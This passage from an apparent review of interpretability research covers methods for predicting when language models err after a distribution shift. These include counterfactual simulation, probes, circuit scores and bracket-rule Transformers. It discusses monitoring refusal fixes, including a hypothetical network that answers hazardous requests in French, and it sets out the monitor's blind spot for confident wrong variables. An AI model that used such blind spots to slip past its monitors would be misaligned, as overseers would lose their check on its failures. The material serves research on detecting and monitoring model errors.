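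They compared these two methods with confidence scores and correctness probes. A confidence score is the average log-probability the model gives to the tokens in its own response, counting either the first few tokens or only those that state the answer. They computed each version at two temperatures, which control how even the probabilities are.

A correctness probe is a linear classifier that uses a model's activations to predict whether its answer is right. The researchers trained probes on the background variables, the last token of the prompt, and the causal variables. With these probes, they could separate the question of which activations to use from the question of how to use them.

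### Results on prices, names, cities and exam questions

On familiar inputs, the causal variables made little consistent difference. Across the four tasks, probes at the last token scored AUC-ROCs between 0.80 and 0.96, while the better version of counterfactual simulation scored between 0.79 and almost 1. On MMLU, the model's own confidence was a slightly better predictor than either.

The gaps were wider on shifted inputs. The table gives AUC-ROCs for five of the shifts, with at least one from each task.

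| Shift | Model's accuracy | Best confidence score | Probe at last token | Probe on causal variable | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in another currency | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| City prompt in Japanese | 90% → 86% | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| City examples all from Suriname | 90% → 72% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
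| Exam with a misleading fifth option | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

Across the five tasks, counterfactual simulation was the best predictor on 8 of the 10 shifts. Huang and colleagues report that it improved average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. The best earlier method, a confidence score, averages 0.72 over the ten shifts, so counterfactual simulation would average about 0.86 if the gain is in percentage points, or 0.82 if it is relative.

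Much of the advantage comes from using the right activations. On the six shifts involving prices, names and cities, probes at the last token average 0.70, while the same kind of probe on the causal variables averages 0.81. When the researchers rephrased the name task as a short story with a question, the last-token probe fell to 0.44, which is worse than guessing. MMLU is uninformative here because its causal variable is at the last token, so the two probes have the same scores.

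Copying the variable raised the AUC-ROC from 0.81 to 0.997 with Chinese names, but added only 0.01 to 0.03 on the two city shifts. On those shifts, someone with enough wrong answers to train a probe would lose little by skipping the copying.

The evidence for value probing is weaker. Huang and colleagues claim in the abstract of their ICML paper that both of their methods beat causal-agnostic features (those chosen without regard to their causal role) on shifted inputs. Value probing does so on average across the eight shifts outside the Harry Potter task, scoring 0.74 against 0.71 for the last-token probe. But the last-token probe was far better on the city task. Value probing also barely beat the best confidence score (0.73), which requires no interpretability.

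### City prompts with misleading examples

The altered prompt gives two examples of cities in the same country, each with the country named, and then asks about a city in a different country. Huang and colleagues repeated the test with seven countries, which produced shifts of different severity.

| Country in the examples | Model's accuracy | Confidence scores, worst to best | Counterfactual simulation |
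|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 89% | 0.88–0.93 | 0.93 |
| China | 88% | 0.86–0.90 | 0.92 |
| Italy | 87% | 0.89–0.91 | 0.93 |
| India | 85% | 0.88–0.91 | 0.93 |
| Zimbabwe | 82% | 0.83–0.90 | 0.95 |
| Panama | 78% | 0.67–0.79 | 0.93 |
| Suriname | 72% | 0.50–0.74 | 0.93 |

(The paper's main results table puts the accuracy for Panama, 78%, above the scores for Suriname and swaps two of the confidence scores. The figures here follow the appendix.)

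For the first four countries, the best confidence score predicts errors about as well as counterfactual simulation and takes almost no compute. Counterfactual simulation is much better only when the examples come from Panama or Suriname. But people who monitor a model usually don't know how far their inputs have shifted, so a predictor that stays at 0.93 throughout is useful even if it is often no better than one that takes less compute.

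This is probably because the model tends to repeat the country from the examples. If so, it may be quite confident because it is following a clear pattern, and its confidence would be a poor guide to whether its answer is correct. The activations at the city's name would still encode the right country. Copying them into a prompt without the misleading examples would give a different answer, and the resulting low score would indicate the error.

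### Which answer the swaps are compared with

Counterfactual simulation compares the results of its swaps with an expected answer. For tasks with a single variable between input and output, Huang and colleagues define the expected answer as the model's own answer to the new input. The method can therefore run on inputs whose correct answer is unknown, but it will miss an error if the variable clearly holds the wrong value.

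Suppose the model has learned that Cayenne is in Suriname, when it is in French Guiana. It answers "Suriname", and copying the variable into any verified input makes the model answer "Suriname" there too. The score is therefore 1, which doesn't reveal the mistake.

The hypothetical network that refuses hazardous requests in English but answers them in French had three possible faults. The table shows which of these faults counterfactual simulation would detect with each choice of expected answer.

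| Why the network answers a hazardous French request | Compared with its own answer | Compared with the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| It wrongly records the request as harmless | missed | detected |
| It records the hazard but ignores it in French text | detected | missed |
| It records the hazard but the French text overrides it | detected | missed |

In the first row, the copied variable makes a hazardous English request go through. That agrees with what the network did in French, so nothing looks wrong. In the other two rows, the copied variable triggers a refusal, which disagrees with what the network did but agrees with what it should have done. (The earlier three-unit network, whose wrong output of 0 passed as correct, assumed a comparison with the right answer. Compared with the network's own output, the same swap would have raised an alarm.)

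The first row is the worrying one for someone checking a safety fix, because not recognising a hazardous request is an obvious way for a refusal to fail. Comparing with the right answer would detect this fault, but anyone who knows the right answer can check the output directly.

The blind spot could be smaller in practice than in these examples. Counterfactual simulation still had an AUC-ROC of 0.91 on ordinary city prompts, where many errors presumably come from gaps in the model's knowledge. This suggests that the model often stores a country it doesn't know well in a weak or unstable form, though nobody has counted how many of the errors the method missed were confident.

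The paper is less clear about the name task, where the variable records whether the right name comes first or second. It says that the variable's expected value is "inferred from either the source input or the test example output". Inferring it from the input means applying the rule to the sentence, which amounts to using the right answer. The paper's diagram of the procedure fits both readings, because it shows only that the researchers know each new output and whether it was correct, and use swaps to work out the variable's value.

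This affects how to interpret the AUC-ROC of 0.997 on Chinese names. If the researchers compared with the model's own answers, almost none of the errors came from a position variable firmly set to the wrong value. If they compared with the right answers, almost all of the errors came from a position variable that was wrong or too weak. The score would also be much less impressive in the second case, because a program that applied the rule to each sentence would score 1.

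### Does a higher IIA mean better predictions?

Huang and colleagues claim on their poster that IIA "reliably predicts model output correctness". The evidence is a chart in the paper comparing candidate variables found in different places and with different numbers of directions. Variables with a higher IIA generally also had a higher AUC-ROC.

Some connection is unsurprising because counterfactual simulation is much like an IIA test in which the new input is always the source. If copying a set of activations hardly affects the output, the resulting scores provide little information about any input.

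But Huang and colleagues find that once IIA is close to 1, further increases no longer improve prediction. Some variables in early layers have a high IIA but predict poorly. The researchers suggest that the model computes these variables easily whether or not its final answer is right.

For example, in the price task, suppose an early layer stores the item's price as 8.50. Copying that value into another question would change the answer as expected, so its IIA could be close to 100%. But if the model reads prices correctly and sometimes makes mistakes later, when comparing them with the limits, the stored price will be the same whether the answer is right or wrong, even though it is a cause of the answer.

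A high IIA thus seems necessary but not sufficient for good predictions. Raising IIA from 95% to 99% improves the explanation, but the chart gives no reason to expect it to improve predictions of which answers will be wrong.

The chart also provides little evidence about shifted inputs. Its caption refers to in-distribution settings, although the text describes it as predicting "OOD correctness". A different chart, covering names and cities, is more relevant. Huang and colleagues trained probes at many places in the network and found that many could predict errors on familiar inputs, but very few could after a shift. Those few were mostly in places where interventions changed the answer. This is good evidence for choosing causal variables over other activations, but it doesn't show that small differences in IIA matter.

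They also propose using prediction as a second test of an explanation. If two candidate variables have similar IIAs, researchers would prefer the one that better predicts errors. This would help rule out variables like the stored price.

### What the method requires

A correctness probe has to learn from wrong answers, which can be hard to collect. For every task except the Harry Potter task, the training set had 2,048 answers, half of them wrong. In the price task, about 4% of answers are wrong, so finding 1,024 errors requires checking about 25,600 answers.

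Huang and colleagues list counterfactual simulation as needing no wrong answers, since DAS learns from correct ones. That may slightly understate what the method needs. According to one caption, they chose where to intervene by how well interchange interventions worked on verified inputs. Another caption lists layers around the one with the highest AUC-ROC, and computing AUC-ROC requires some wrong answers.

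The method requires a lot of computation. If an answer has N tokens, an ordinary run takes N passes through the network, and each verified input adds another N. For the price task, the researchers used up to 98 tokens, so with 16 verified inputs a single answer would take up to 1,568 extra passes. A confidence score requires no extra passes. The added computation is easier to justify before release than during use, because a team could run the method once over a large set of unlabelled prompts and read only the lowest-scoring answers.

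Someone also has to propose and verify a high-level causal model. Huang and colleagues took theirs from earlier research. A partial causal model can help, as on MMLU, where the 57 subjects share only the task of selecting one of the listed options. But the advantage there was modest, with the causal method scoring 0.81 on questions with the misleading fifth option, against 0.77 for the language model's own confidence.

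The evidence on larger models is thin. On familiar city prompts, counterfactual simulation scored 0.88 with a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 0.65 for the best confidence score. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the best confidence score reached 0.90, and the researchers did not try counterfactual simulation because of the computation it required. They tested neither model on shifted inputs.

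### The same methods applied to code

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) tries both methods on a more practical problem. A language model writes a program and then answers "Yes" or "No" when asked whether the program is correct. The aim is to predict, without running the program, whether this answer is right, so that people can run resource-intensive tests only on the doubtful cases.

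The high-level causal model has one variable, the language model's assessment of the program. DAS learned where this variable is represented at the last token of the prompt, using only programs that the language model had judged correctly. Counterfactual simulation copied the variable from the run on a new program into 16 verified runs and averaged the probability of the original verdict on the new program. Because that verdict is the language model's own answer, a confident misjudgment would look reliable.

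The experiments used two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, and two kinds of distribution shift. One changed the programming language among Python, C++ and Java. The other changed the benchmark between LiveCodeBench, which contains algorithmic puzzles, and BigCodeBench, which contains practical tasks that use software libraries.

With Qwen3-Coder, value probing was the most robust method when the language changed. Its AUC-ROC was 0.09 higher than that of the model's confidence, compared with 0.11 higher when the language stayed the same. It was also 0.04 higher on average than that of the best non-causal method. With gpt-oss, no method was clearly best. When the benchmark changed, no method reliably predicted whether a verdict was right.

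This is a partial replication at best, with a real but small advantage on one model and one kind of shift. It also reverses the ranking of the two methods. Campos and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from the learned subspace and not from the intervention, so the 16 extra runs seem unnecessary. This may be because the variable is at the last token, where the model produces its verdict. By then, little in the background can still override the variable, and counterfactual simulation works best when something overrides it. In the city task, the variable is at the city's name, so the misleading examples can still influence the answer afterwards.

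Campos and colleagues also tried to predict whether the programs themselves were correct, and found that AUC-ROC can be misleading. Suppose a model writes ten programs for an easy problem, nine of them correct, and ten for a hard problem, one of them correct. A predictor that gives every program for the easy problem the same high score, and every program for the hard problem the same low score, has an AUC-ROC of 0.90, but it doesn't separate correct programs from incorrect ones for the same problem. Campos and colleagues found that predictors of program correctness carried over from one benchmark to another largely because they detected difficult problems, and that they had limited ability to rank programs for the same problem.

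The same question applies to MMLU, where a predictor could score well by detecting which subjects the model often gets wrong. Such a predictor would still help someone decide which answers to check, but it would provide little evidence about whether the model had carried out the verified mechanism on a particular question.

### Deriving misleading inputs from a mechanism

All of these methods need the new input before they can predict whether the model's answer will be wrong. By contrast, in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width, and used the mechanism to work out in advance what kind of input would cause errors.

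The model has to decide whether the next word fits on the line without seeing the page. In the main example, lines have at most 50 characters and the current one has 42. If the next word is "tin", the line grows to 46 characters and the word fits. If it is "aluminum", the line would reach 51, so the model should start a new line first.

The traced computation has several stages. Attention heads in the first layers count the characters since the last line break by adding up token lengths. Other heads compare this count with the width of earlier lines to estimate how much room is left. The model then compares that room with the length of the word it is about to write.

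Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses the count by replacing the part of the activations typical of 42 characters with the part typical of other counts. Changing six dimensions was enough to change the model's decision about the line break. This is similar to an interchange intervention, except that the new values are averaged over many inputs instead of taken from a single source input.

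They then examined what the important heads do in other kinds of text. Heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one sometimes attended to "@@" instead. These characters mark the start of a section in git diffs, which are records of changes to code, and counting from there can make sense in that setting. The researchers therefore reasoned that "@@" might disrupt the count in ordinary prose.

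Inserting "@@" into the aluminum example, without changing the length of the line, stopped the model from predicting the line break properly. The heads attended to "@@" as well as the previous line break, as the explanation implied. The same insertion also misled the model when it was asked directly which of two lines was shorter.

They tried 180 different pairs in the same places to see whether any odd characters would have the same effect. Before the insertion, the model gave a line break a probability of 0.79. Most pairs lowered this only moderately, and the line break usually remained the most likely next token. A few pairs disrupted the prediction badly, and most of those looked like code or delimiters. Pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads generally did more damage.

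This comes closer than an AUC-ROC to what a team needs before release, because the mechanism suggested both a weakness and which inputs would trigger it. Of the three faults, "@@" causes the one in which the model sets a variable wrongly. Counterfactual simulation can miss this kind of error when it compares with the model's own answer.

Still, the prediction was narrow. It concerned one behaviour of one model, and all 180 insertions went into the same example. The researchers learned about "@@" by observing the heads on a wide range of text, so knowing the mechanism helped them decide where to look but wasn't enough to reveal the weakness. They also didn't compare their approach with trial and error. Someone who knew nothing about attention heads could have tried the same number of character pairs and noticed which ones caused trouble. Knowing the mechanism would be more valuable where there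 are too many candidates to try, but nobody has tested whether it saves effort there.

It also took experts a great deal of work to trace. Automated tools might make such forecasts easier, but an early test was discouraging. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* introduces CHIVE, a system that finds unexpected behaviour in language models and tests how it changes when someone edits the prompt. When AI agents had to predict the results of these edits, those with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than those that only read the transcript.

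The accompanying paper, *Would this change your answer?* (2026), also tested whether a model's own account of its behaviour helps with such predictions. For two Qwen models, the untrained model's explanations did not help any of five predictor models. After training, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific and confident but often wrong. These results do not count against verified causal variables, since the post describes the tools as reading activations rather than intervening on them.

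## Predicting a model's rule from patterns across many trained models

Gurnee and colleagues checked their forecast about "@@" on only one model. Li, Wattenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small Transformers that agree on tested inputs but often disagree on shifted ones, and looked for internal patterns on ordinary inputs that go with one rule or another. (The bucketing procedure comes from a separate paper, by Li, Tan and colleagues.)

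### Two rules that agree on every training string

Each network reads a string of opening and closing brackets and answers "true" or "false". Under the counting rule, the answer is "true" if the string has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nesting rule also requires each closing bracket to come after the opening bracket it pairs with.

| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | First-symbol rule | In the training data? |
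|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | true | true | true | yes |
| `((()` | false | false | true | yes |
| `)))(` | false | false | false | yes |
| `))((()` | true | false | false | no |
| `())(` | true | false | true | no |

Half of the training strings satisfy both rules and half satisfy neither, so a network can classify them all correctly using either rule. The 1,000 shifted strings satisfy the counting rule but not the nesting rule, because their counts are equal but their order is wrong. Li and colleagues score them by the nesting rule, so a network that rejects them all gets 100% and one that accepts them all gets 0%. The score indicates only which rule a network follows, not whether that rule is correct, because the training data fit both rules equally well.

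The researchers varied the number of layers (one, two or three), the number of attention heads per layer (two or four) and the strength of weight decay (three levels), which penalizes large weights during training. For each of the 18 combinations, they trained 15 networks with different random starting weights and orderings of the data. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on tested strings.

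Sixty-six networks accepted all of the shifted strings, and 61 of those networks had one layer. Another 28, all with two or three layers, rejected at least 90% of the strings, but only three networks rejected every one. Many of the three-layer networks fell between these two groups. Chance had a large effect, and in the most extreme cases, changing only the starting weights or only the order of the training data moved the score by more than 90 percentage points.

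### A third rule that nobody planned

Eighteen networks scored about 55% on the shifted strings and gave nearly identical answers. They accepted any string that starts with an opening bracket, and about 55% of the shifted strings start with a closing one. On tested strings, this first-symbol rule would wrongly accept half of the "false" examples and score 75%. The 18 networks scored at least 99% there, so they must have used something else on those strings.

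All 18 came from the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay. Li and colleagues think the rule is left over from early training. Many one-layer networks seem to pass through a first-symbol stage, and weight decay probably removes what remains of it. In the 18 networks, the leftover mechanism had no detectable effect on answers to the test inputs but determined their answers on the shifted inputs.

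The researchers found this group by comparing the networks' answers on shifted strings, not by inspecting their internals. This limits what the rest of the study can show, because its internal predictor distinguishes between two rules the researchers already had in mind.

### Attention heads that track nesting

The network gives its answer at a marker that follows the last bracket. From there, each attention head distributes its attention over the earlier symbols, and the researchers compared this distribution with the depth at each position. Depth is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones:

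$$d(j) = o(j) - c(j).$$

The depths for `))((()` are −1, −2, −1, 0, 1 and 0. A negative depth means a closing bracket came too early, so a string with equal counts breaks the nesting rule exactly when some depth is negative.

A head tracks depth on a string if a single threshold separates the two kinds of position, with all the negative depths on one side and all the others on the other. Li and colleagues call it a hierarchical head if it does this on at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds. They found two main types:

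- A violation-detecting head gives more attention to the negative positions, which in `))((()` are the first three.
- A sign-matching head goes by the depth at the end of the string. If the string ends below zero, the head favours negative positions, and otherwise it favours the rest. Since `))((()` ends at zero, the head favours the last three symbols.

Of the networks with hierarchical heads on tested strings, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% had only the violation-detecting type, and 8% had both. One-layer networks had neither type, and none learned to nest. This is probably because a head can't select positions by depth until an earlier layer has computed the depth.

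On shifted strings, 25% of the heads classified as sign-matching on the tested strings became violation-detecting. The design of the data may explain this. A training string with both kinds of position breaks the nesting rule, so it must also break the counting rule and therefore never ends at depth zero, whereas every shifted string does. The strings used for classification therefore cannot distinguish a head that favours negative positions only when the final depth is below zero from one that also does so when the final depth is zero. Labelling a head "sign-matching" meant assuming how it would behave at a final depth of zero, which those strings could not test.

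### How well the heads predict the rule

Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head on tested strings rejected most of the shifted strings. Of all the networks that rejected most shifted strings, 68% had such a head. Having a head is therefore good evidence that a network uses nesting, while lacking one is weaker evidence that it uses counting. The 96% figure partly reflects the two-layer networks with the strongest weight decay, all of which rejected most shifted strings whether or not they had a head.

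Hyperparameters, the choices made before training such as depth and weight decay, are a tougher comparison. Li and colleagues tested how well each source of information could identify the networks in the nesting cluster. They also tested a predictor that used nothing specific to nesting, just general attention statistics such as the largest weight and the share of attention on the end of the string.

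| Predictor | AUC-ROC on randomly chosen held-out networks | AUC-ROC within one held-out setting |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameters | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |

If the new networks come from the same mix of settings, knowing how each was trained is more informative than looking inside it. The test almost guarantees the hyperparameter predictor's sharp drop in the second column, because every network in a held-out setting has the same depth and weight decay. The only hyperparameter left to distinguish them is the number of heads per layer, which had no significant effect.

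The 0.73 is the useful result because it comes from networks trained by the same recipe, which differ mainly by chance. Even among these, the heads helped to separate networks that nest from those that don't. The predictor based on attention statistics did slightly better, although it had learned only from networks in other settings. The hierarchical heads are easier for a person to understand, but the concept of nesting didn't improve the forecast.

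For this task, anyone who suspected that a network was counting could test it on `())(`. A predictor based on the network's internals is more valuable when people can't run the shifted inputs or can't judge the answers.

### What happens when the attention patterns are removed

The heads might predict the nesting rule without carrying it out. Li and colleagues tested the heads' causal role with ablation, which removes or neutralises part of a network. They made every head attend equally to all earlier symbols, which removes any preference for particular depths but leaves everything else unchanged.

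Earlier theoretical work had shown that a network with even attention can still check whether brackets are nested correctly. Roughly, the first layer can average the symbols up to each position, counting an opening bracket as 1 and a closing one as −1. This average is negative wherever the depth is negative, and a second layer can detect at the end of the string whether that happened anywhere.

Ablation lowered the shifted score in networks whose heads detected violations on shifted strings, as one would expect if the heads were helping. It raised the score in networks whose heads were sign-matching on those strings, so these heads had been suppressing the rule even though their presence predicts it. This makes some sense because, on a string such as `))((()`, a sign-matching head attends to the symbols that obey the rule and neglects the ones that break it. Replacing each head's attention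 with its average pattern gave similar results, as did ablating one head at a time, though the effects of single-head ablation were weaker.

The contrast depends on classifying the heads by their behaviour on shifted strings. When heads were classified by their behaviour on tested strings, ablating either type tended to lower the score on shifted strings. Someone with only the tested strings would therefore not have known which heads were lowering that score.

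Ablating attention on tested strings would not have helped much with prediction either. It reduced accuracy on those strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on tested and shifted accuracy were weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues suggest that the networks have backup circuits that compensate on familiar strings but become unreliable on shifted ones.

Counting is an obvious backup in this task because it is enough for every tested string, so a network that lost its ability to nest but could still count would score just as well on the tests. The low correlation may also be partly due to the limited range of the tested scores, which all began near 100% and mostly barely moved. In either case, an ablation that does no harm on tested inputs is weak evidence that the component doesn't matter on other inputs.

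### Turning statements into questions

The second population consists of 79 language models that turn English statements into yes/no questions. Each has six layers and about 19 million parameters, and they differ essentially only in their random seeds. They learned from examples like "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", which becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" Two rules fit these examples: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the main clause's auxiliary to the front.

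The rules turn "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" into different questions. Moving the main auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" All the models did perfectly on familiar sentences but varied on sentences of this kind.

The researchers searched the first three layers of each model for an attention head that, just before the model writes the question, puts more than 20% of its attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. They found such a head in 59 of the 79 models. Of these 59, 76% favoured the main auxiliary on shifted sentences, and that 76% made up 85% of all the models that did so.

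Those percentages imply that about 45 of the 59 models with the head used the hierarchical rule, compared with about 8 of the 20 without it. The head is informative, but guessing "hierarchical" for every model would have been right about two thirds of the time. In a cross-validated test, the head predicted which models belonged to the hierarchical cluster with an AUC-ROC of 0.76.

Ablating the heads changed the shifted score by less than one percentage point on average, so the heads seem neither to support nor to suppress the rule. Li and colleagues therefore treat the reversal in the bracket networks as proof that a head's causal role can differ from what it predicts, but not as a general law.

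### Ranking image classifiers by their circuits

Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (*Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, 2026) tried to predict how accurate a model will be after a distribution shift without identifying its rule. They trained 48 image classifiers on three of four image styles (photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches) and tested them on the fourth. For each class, such as "dog", they extracted a separate circuit for each training style. A circuit here is a sparse set of neurons and connections behind the classification.

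A model should do well on a new style, they reason, if its circuit for dogs stays the same across styles and remains different from its circuit for horses. With $c$ classes, and with $S_{ij}$ for the similarity between the circuit for class $i$ in one style and class $j$ in another, their score is

$$\mathrm{CAS} = \frac{1}{c}\sum_i S_{ii} - \frac{1}{c(c-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} S_{ij}.$$

If the dog circuits have a similarity of 0.8 and the horse circuits 0.7, and the two comparisons of dog with horse give 0.3 and 0.2, the score is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

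Ranking the 48 models by this circuit score agreed closely with ranking them by accuracy on the new style, with a rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. The best standard measure of activation similarity tested reached 0.58. But ordinary accuracy on held-out pictures in the training styles reached 0.73 and is far easier to compute. In one test of model selection, trying models in order of circuit score would have found the best one within five attempts, compared with seven for ordinary accuracy.

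The 48 models cover four architectures, four training methods and three kinds of regularisation, with one model for each recipe. No two models therefore differ only by chance, and pairs like that made the bracket study convincing. The scores also cluster by training method, so the circuit score may be measuring something already known from the recipe.

Banerjee and colleagues also prove that the chance of ranking two models in the wrong order by this score shrinks in proportion to the number of styles sampled. The proof assumes that the styles are drawn at random from the range that matters, and it covers only the ranking by circuit score. They assume that this ranking matches the ranking by accuracy, and they checked that assumption by experiment. They caution that a high score is not evidence that any individual prediction is correct.

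### Causal features and predictive features

The bracket results seem to conflict with those of Huang and colleagues, who found that features with a causal role were the most robust predictors of errors, but the two studies vary different things. Within one fixed network, there is little reason to expect a feature that doesn't influence the answer to change when the answer is wrong. Across many networks, the weights differ, and the training that produces a rule can also produce by-products. A by-product may indicate which rule a network learned even if it contributes nothing to that rule or interferes with it.

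The bracket study also did not test a verified causal abstraction. Li and colleagues removed attention patterns to see whether the networks needed them, but they did not use interchange interventions or DAS to align a high-level causal model with any network. Their results show that an attention pattern can predict a rule without implementing it, but they do not show whether a verified variable would have predicted the rule better.

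Their networks would be a good place to test this. Suppose the high-level model has one variable for "equal counts" and another for "depth never negative". Both are true on `(())` and false on `)))(`. Copying only the second variable from `)))(` into the run on `(())` creates the combination that defines the shifted strings, equal counts but negative depth, using only training strings. A network that checks nesting should now answer "false", while one that only compares counts should still answer "true". A researcher could make this prediction for all 270 networks before running any shifted strings. The search for the second variable could find a dormant pathway in a counting network and make it look as if the network checks nesting, but comparing the predictions with the known outcomes would show how often that happens.

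### Whether prediction is enough

Li and colleagues call their position instrumentalist, after the view in the philosophy of science that a theory is a tool for predicting observations and need not describe reality. On this view, "the network uses nesting" is a useful statement if researchers can infer it from traces in the network and it leads to correct predictions, whether or not those traces causally affect the network's behaviour. *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier workshop paper by the same group, used the bracket task to challenge the idea that only causal intervention can explain a model's behaviour.

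Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that interpretability could become a way of evaluating models if its claims were falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They imagine a translation model trained on text in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form in Spanish could be responding to "doctor" or to "male", and only the first would be a bias. Both readings fit any number of similar sentences but lead to different predictions for a female doctor, so a researcher has to commit to a prediction and test it.

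Lee and colleagues rate four common families of methods against their three criteria, and none meets all three. They rate attention as failing every criterion, including prediction. The bracket study is at least a small counterexample on prediction, since attention patterns on training strings did predict what unseen networks would do. It is less clear whether those patterns would meet the other two criteria, because a quarter of the sign-matching heads changed type on shifted strings.

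The main objection to instrumentalism is that a correlation may also fail after a distribution shift. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point to probes that work well until the inputs change. They argue that success on a test task supports a wider claim only if it rules out other internal explanations that would do equally well on the test but fail in the cases that matter. Researchers who know which assumption a method relies on can check it before deployment.

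This is a good argument against trusting a bare correlation, but it applies to causal evidence too. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge this in an example about refusals. If changing some activations makes a model refuse, this supports a claim about the conditions tested, but it doesn't show that the mechanism will still work on new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). Similarly, in the bracket networks, the effects of ablations on tested strings were a poor guide to their effects on shifted ones.

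*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) helps explain why both kinds of evidence can mislead. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper accepts the pragmatic view that explanations are tools but argues that they need the same statistical discipline as any other inference. Predictive methods are limited because many explanations can fit the same data, and causal methods can be misled by backup pathways like those suspected in the bracket networks. The paper therefore recommends testing each finding against explicit alternatives, such as the same analysis on a network with random weights. In the bracket study, the most important alternative was prediction from hyperparameters, which worked better on randomly chosen networks.

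How much causal evidence a team needs seems to depend on how it plans to use the prediction. A team choosing among models from similar training runs can reasonably rely on a correlation that has held up on unseen models, but getting enough models to study is difficult. Li and colleagues trained hundreds of tiny models with known outcomes, and they expect the approach to be harder at larger scale, where individual heads matter less and random variation has a smaller effect. Few teams could train a large language model even twice, but a team might be able to apply the same fine-tuning fix fifty times with different random seeds and study the resulting population of fixes.

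Relying on a correlation is riskier when a team is changing a model. Sign-matching heads on shifted strings are correlated with nesting because the same training tends to produce both. A researcher relying on that correlation would expect removing a network's sign-matching attention to make it nest less, but when Li and colleagues removed it, the networks nested more. A fix also changes a model in a way that the original training did not, so a pattern that reliably identified the model's rule before the fix may be misleading afterwards.

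## Tests on fixes: unlearning, model editing and fine-tuning

The bracket networks learned their rules from scratch, whereas a model being fixed already has working mechanisms. A fix may remove a mechanism, block it, or block only one of the routes to it. These outcomes can produce the same behavior on tested inputs but different behavior on others, so knowing the mechanism should be especially useful here.

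### An instruction to forget Harry Potter

The Harry Potter instruction was the only fix among the five tasks that Huang and colleagues studied. The model should reveal nothing about the answer when asked which book a passage comes from. The researchers used only passages the model could identify, so that a refusal would be due to the instruction rather than ignorance. They searched the responses for the books' titles and the author's name, then checked every failure by hand.

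Their high-level causal model has one intermediate variable, which records whether to refuse. They located it in layer 18, a little over halfway through the network, at the last token of the prompt. At that point, the network has processed the whole request but has not begun its response.

The instruction worked in 97% of cases with the original prompts, which had passages of 10 to 64 words. It worked in 96% with 128-word passages and in 92% with a rephrased request. "Rephrased" is slightly misleading, because in the example that Huang and colleagues print, the question keeps its wording and a new line at the end asks the model to start its answer with "Book: ". That line pushes the model towards naming a book, which may be why this change caused more failures than the longer passages did.

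The table shows how well several methods separated successful refusals from failures, as AUC-ROCs.

| Predictor | Original prompts | Longer passages | Rephrased request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the first few tokens | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Confidence in the answer tokens | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| Probe at the last prompt token | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Value probing | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
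| Counterfactual simulation | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.77 |

On longer passages, the model's confidence in its answer tokens predicted failures better than counterfactual simulation, which copies the refusal variable into verified inputs and checks the outputs. On rephrased requests, counterfactual simulation scored higher than the best confidence score (0.77 against 0.74), but the difference is smaller than the spread of the simulation's results across samples of the data (0.056). Neither shift gives clear evidence that the verified variable predicts failures better than confidence does.

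The better argument for counterfactual simulation is that it was reasonably good on both shifts, while the ranking of the two confidence scores reversed between them. Confidence in the answer tokens was excellent on longer passages but no better than guessing on rephrased requests. A team has to choose a score before it knows which shift is coming, and testing on the original prompts would not have helped it choose, because the two confidence scores performed almost equally there.

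For prices and cities, most of the advantage came from looking at the right activations. The refusal variable is at the last prompt token, so the probe already had the right activations, but its score still fell from 0.94 to 0.65 on rephrased requests. The copying itself therefore seems to have helped in this case.

The swaps may not have tested the refusal variable thoroughly. Huang and colleagues trained DAS on pairs of correctly answered inputs, and in this task a correct answer is a refusal. They mention only Harry Potter passages when describing the data. If the pairs contained nothing else, each swap copied one refusal into another, and the model would have refused regardless of what the swapped activations carried. The English-speaking cities in the bucketing study had the same problem. If all the pairs here were refusals, the evidence that layer 18 carries the decision would come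 from the AUC-ROCs and earlier research on refusals, and the IIA would add little.

Failures in this task are also easier to monitor than those of most real fixes. The keyword search that labelled the failures could run on every answer in deployment and would catch nearly all the failures without any interpretability. The experiment is useful as a stand-in for fixes whose failures are harder to recognise.

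### What an AUC-ROC of 0.77 means in use

Suppose a team uses the counterfactual simulation scores as an alarm on rephrased requests. The AUC-ROC doesn't determine where to set the threshold, so take, purely as an illustration, an alarm that catches 70% of failures and also goes off for 30% of sound answers. (If the scores for failures and for sound answers follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC-ROC of 0.77 allows almost exactly this.)

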